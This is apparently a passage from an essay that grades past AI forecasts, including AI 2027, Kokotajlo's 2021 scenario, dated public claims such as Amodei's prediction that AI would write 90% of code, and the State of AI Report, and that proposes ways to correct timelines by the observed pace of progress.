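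- **Time horizons.** METR's measurements at 80% success were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' model that matched the scenario. Against the curve they had published, which contained an error, the pace was 66%.

The result depends on how you average. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the forecasters chose to average within each category first, to keep compute from dominating, and got 65%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A reader who cares more about compute could defend a figure 20 points higher than the forecasters' own.

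One score was low partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario, so measured from that original starting point, AI's help had barely grown. One of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflected this revision rather than slow growth.

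In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and got 70% to 90%, with 75% as their working figure. They had removed the predictions about mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 compute, so the two gradings cover different sets of predictions, and some of the rise may come from dropping a bad miss like SWE-bench. They kept a question about public concern, which was their largest error and has little to do with how fast AI improves. One author later wrote that perhaps they should have left it out, which would have given earlier dates.

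Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It described each year from 2022 to 2026. A reader scored its first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Verdict | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
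| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions marked | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The post gives totals of 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, which don't match its yearly figures. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on those for the year before. Kokotajlo was right that AI revenue would soon cover the cost of training, but wrong that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024. The grader thought that, if anything, he had underestimated how capable AI would become.

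This is a very good record for forecasts written in 2021, but the grader spent only about an hour grading it, relied mainly on intuition, and counted vague statements such as "the hype is building" as predictions. Kokotajlo also didn't attach probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell which statements he was sure of.

### Claims with a date attached

Public claims that AI would do something striking by a certain date did much worse. Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025. Ten were false or probably false, and nine of those overestimated what AI would do. One person predicted that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. The only clear success was the critic Gary Marcus's prediction that no AI system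 would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

Marking a forecast right or wrong doesn't show how far off it was. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, which gave him a Brier score of 0.36. But OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems nine months after the deadline, so McLau looks much closer to the truth than the researchers whose median forecast was 2054.

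The annual State of AI Report (2026) has had the same trouble with timing. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which its writers grade in the following edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, which is 48% fully right, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The writers choose unlikely events on purpose, so 48% is better than it sounds. It may also be a little generous, because they grade their own predictions.

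Up to the 2024 edition, the forecasters did best on what AI companies would do (75% with half credit) and worst on geopolitics and investment (38% each). Many of the events they got wrong did happen, but later than predicted. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war between America and China within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022.

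### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known dated claim of 2025 on 10 March. He said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He also said programmers would still be needed for some work, including setting the overall design, making code fit with other people's and judging security.

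The six months in Amodei's prediction ended on 10 September. He hadn't specified whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, he was plainly wrong. Anthropic's chatbot gave the prediction an F when The Information asked it for a grade that autumn.

Ryan Greenblatt used the more charitable interpretation, that Amodei meant Anthropic's code, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025). Even under that interpretation, the answer depended on what to count.

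| What to count | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code | October 2025 | About 50% |
| The same, for a minority of teams | October 2025 | About 90% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | October 2025 | Probably closer to 90% than 50% |
| Code by the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | January 2026 | 100% |
| Anthropic's code contributions | September 2026 | Over 90% |

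Greenblatt's figures rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them. The January figure comes from Nolan (2026), *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, and describes one enthusiast who had strong reasons to use the product. The data in the last row comes from Anthropic itself.

That October, Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said, when pressed, that it held "on many teams". Greenblatt minded this more than the original error. He thought it was reasonable for journalists to report the first statement, and that a company that wants the public to trust its warnings should clearly correct such statements.

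Greenblatt interpreted "three to six months" as a probability of about 65% that the claim would come true within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50%. Greenblatt had expected a miss, and estimated that he would have gained a little over one bit on Amodei, meaning he gave the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did. That is a useful advantage, but not much of a reason to ignore Amodei's later forecasts.

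Greenblatt guessed that it would instead take nine to 15 months for AI to write 90% of merged code. AI's share at Anthropic had passed 80% by May 2026, after 14 months, and was over 90% by September, after 18. So on the company's own figures, the milestone probably came near the end of Greenblatt's range or a little after it. For code in general, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) looked back skeptically after a year but concluded that 90% of the lines produced that day might well come from AI.

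By then the share of code written by AI was a weaker measure of automation than it had seemed. Suppose an engineer who writes 100 lines a day by hand keeps doing so, and has AI add 900 lines of tests, comments and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 90% of the code but has replaced none of her work. Readers of Greenblatt's post described milder versions of this, and one quoted an Anthropic employee who said that most of the work was in the remaining 10%. Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

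### Why claims of AGI came early and test scores came late

People who predicted AGI or mass automation by 2025 were too early, but forecasts of test scores and revenue were mostly too low. These records seem to contradict each other. There are three common explanations, and the records allow a rough check of each.

The exact predictions in Taylor's list did no better than the vague ones, which suggests that vagueness didn't cause the misses. The predictions about a Millennium Prize problem and a score of 75% were both exact, and both failed. Vagueness matters more after the deadline, because it lets people argue that they were right. "AGI" can mean almost anything, and Amodei's "the code" had at least three readings.

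The wording of a target can also change the forecast. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. In a survey soon afterwards, which defined AGI as AI cheap and able enough to substitute fully for human labour, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Forecasters have to choose how specific to be because, as Lifland told AXRP about *AI 2027*, vague statements are more likely to come true, but detailed ones are more useful to think with, even when each is unlikely.

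Selection explains more, since the people who announce striking predictions are mostly optimists. If selection is the cause, the error should disappear when everyone has to answer the same question, and it does. Hadshar reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for an advanced AI that could pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests, and the experts said 2046. Few of them can have expected AGI in 2025. Much of the contradiction therefore arises because the boldest people made the failed claims while everyone else made the low forecasts.

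Even so, selection can't be the full explanation. The AI Digest's respondents were clearly bullish, and their forecasts of test scores were about right. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. People can therefore make similar forecasts of next year's scores while disagreeing by decades about what those scores imply for the arrival of human-level machines.

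This supports the third explanation, that tests are easier than jobs. RE-Bench is the clearest case, because METR designed it to track the automation of AI research. Respondents forecast 1.1 and AI reached 1.13, far above the 0.66 that the median human expert scored in eight hours. But anyone who expected such a score to mean automated research would have been wrong. As Epoch AI notes, RE-Bench's problems are much tidier than real research. Partial ability is also less useful in a job than on a test. A system that can solve four-fifths of the problems on a test scores 80%, but a system that can do four-fifths of a researcher's job still needs someone else to do the rest.

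The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this as models becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Revenue counts against that view, because customers pay for usefulness rather than test scores, and they paid nearly twice what the AI Digest's respondents expected. One possible explanation is that an assistant can be very valuable without replacing anybody, which would also explain how AI could write most of Anthropic's code while the engineers stayed. If so, revenue and test scores may both keep beating forecasts for some time before a full automated researcher exists.

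### Correcting the next forecast

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the only forecasters who had mostly been too optimistic, and then just slightly. His rule of thumb is that whatever they expect in six months will take six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction about code fits this rule, at the slow end of the range.

A forecast with measurable steps allows a more precise correction:

corrected date = starting date + predicted wait / observed pace

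*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and described AI taking over all coding around the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 75% of the predicted pace, the wait becomes 21/0.75, or 28 months, which ends in August 2027. If events had run at 120% of the predicted pace, the wait would have been 17.5 months.

Kokotajlo uses this method to check his other forecasts, and the results agree fairly well. At 60% of the pace the date would be March 2028, so uncertainty about the pace alone makes the date uncertain by at least half a year.

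The correction can mislead in several situations, such as when the pace is changing. Suppose both gradings are accurate, and the first covers the nine months to the end of 2025 and the second the 16 months to August 2026. At 65%, AI had covered 5.9 months of the scenario by the end of 2025. At 75%, it had covered 12 months by August. It therefore covered 6.1 months of the scenario in the last seven months, a pace of 88%. If that pace continued, the remaining nine months of the scenario would take ten, and AI would take over coding in June 2027 instead of August. However, the graders changed the list of predictions between the two gradings, so part of this acceleration may not be real.

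The pace could also fall. AI Futures Project expects labs' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future. Simply stretching the interval to match 65% of the forecast pace put full coding automation in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Allowing for the slowdown moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Help from AI speeds progress up, so a forecaster who only stretches the interval assumes the two effects will roughly cancel out.

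Another danger is correcting a forecast of one thing by the pace of another. A forecast of RE-Bench scores that proved exactly on time is no evidence that a forecast of automated research will be. Scores near the top of a test are especially poor guides, because gains usually slow when only the hardest problems are left. The SWE-bench result implies a pace of 19%, but within months the best score had risen from 74.5% to 81%. The pace used to correct a date for an automated researcher should come from measures close to the work, such as how much faster researchers get results or how often labs let AI choose experiments. These are also the hardest to measure, as shown by the problems with AI Futures Project's own estimates of how much AI helps researchers.

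*AI 2027* described a most likely course of events, not a median, so stretching its timeline gives a new most likely date. Its authors' median, the date by which they would give even odds, may still be years later. A forecaster with a full spread of dates should stretch all of it, including the early tail.

For many claims, forecasters can't observe the pace of progress. When Musk's date for AI smarter than any human passed, observers learned only that the wait was longer than he had predicted, whether by a month or by 30 years. He then named the following year, but the first miss gave no reason to prefer that date to any other.
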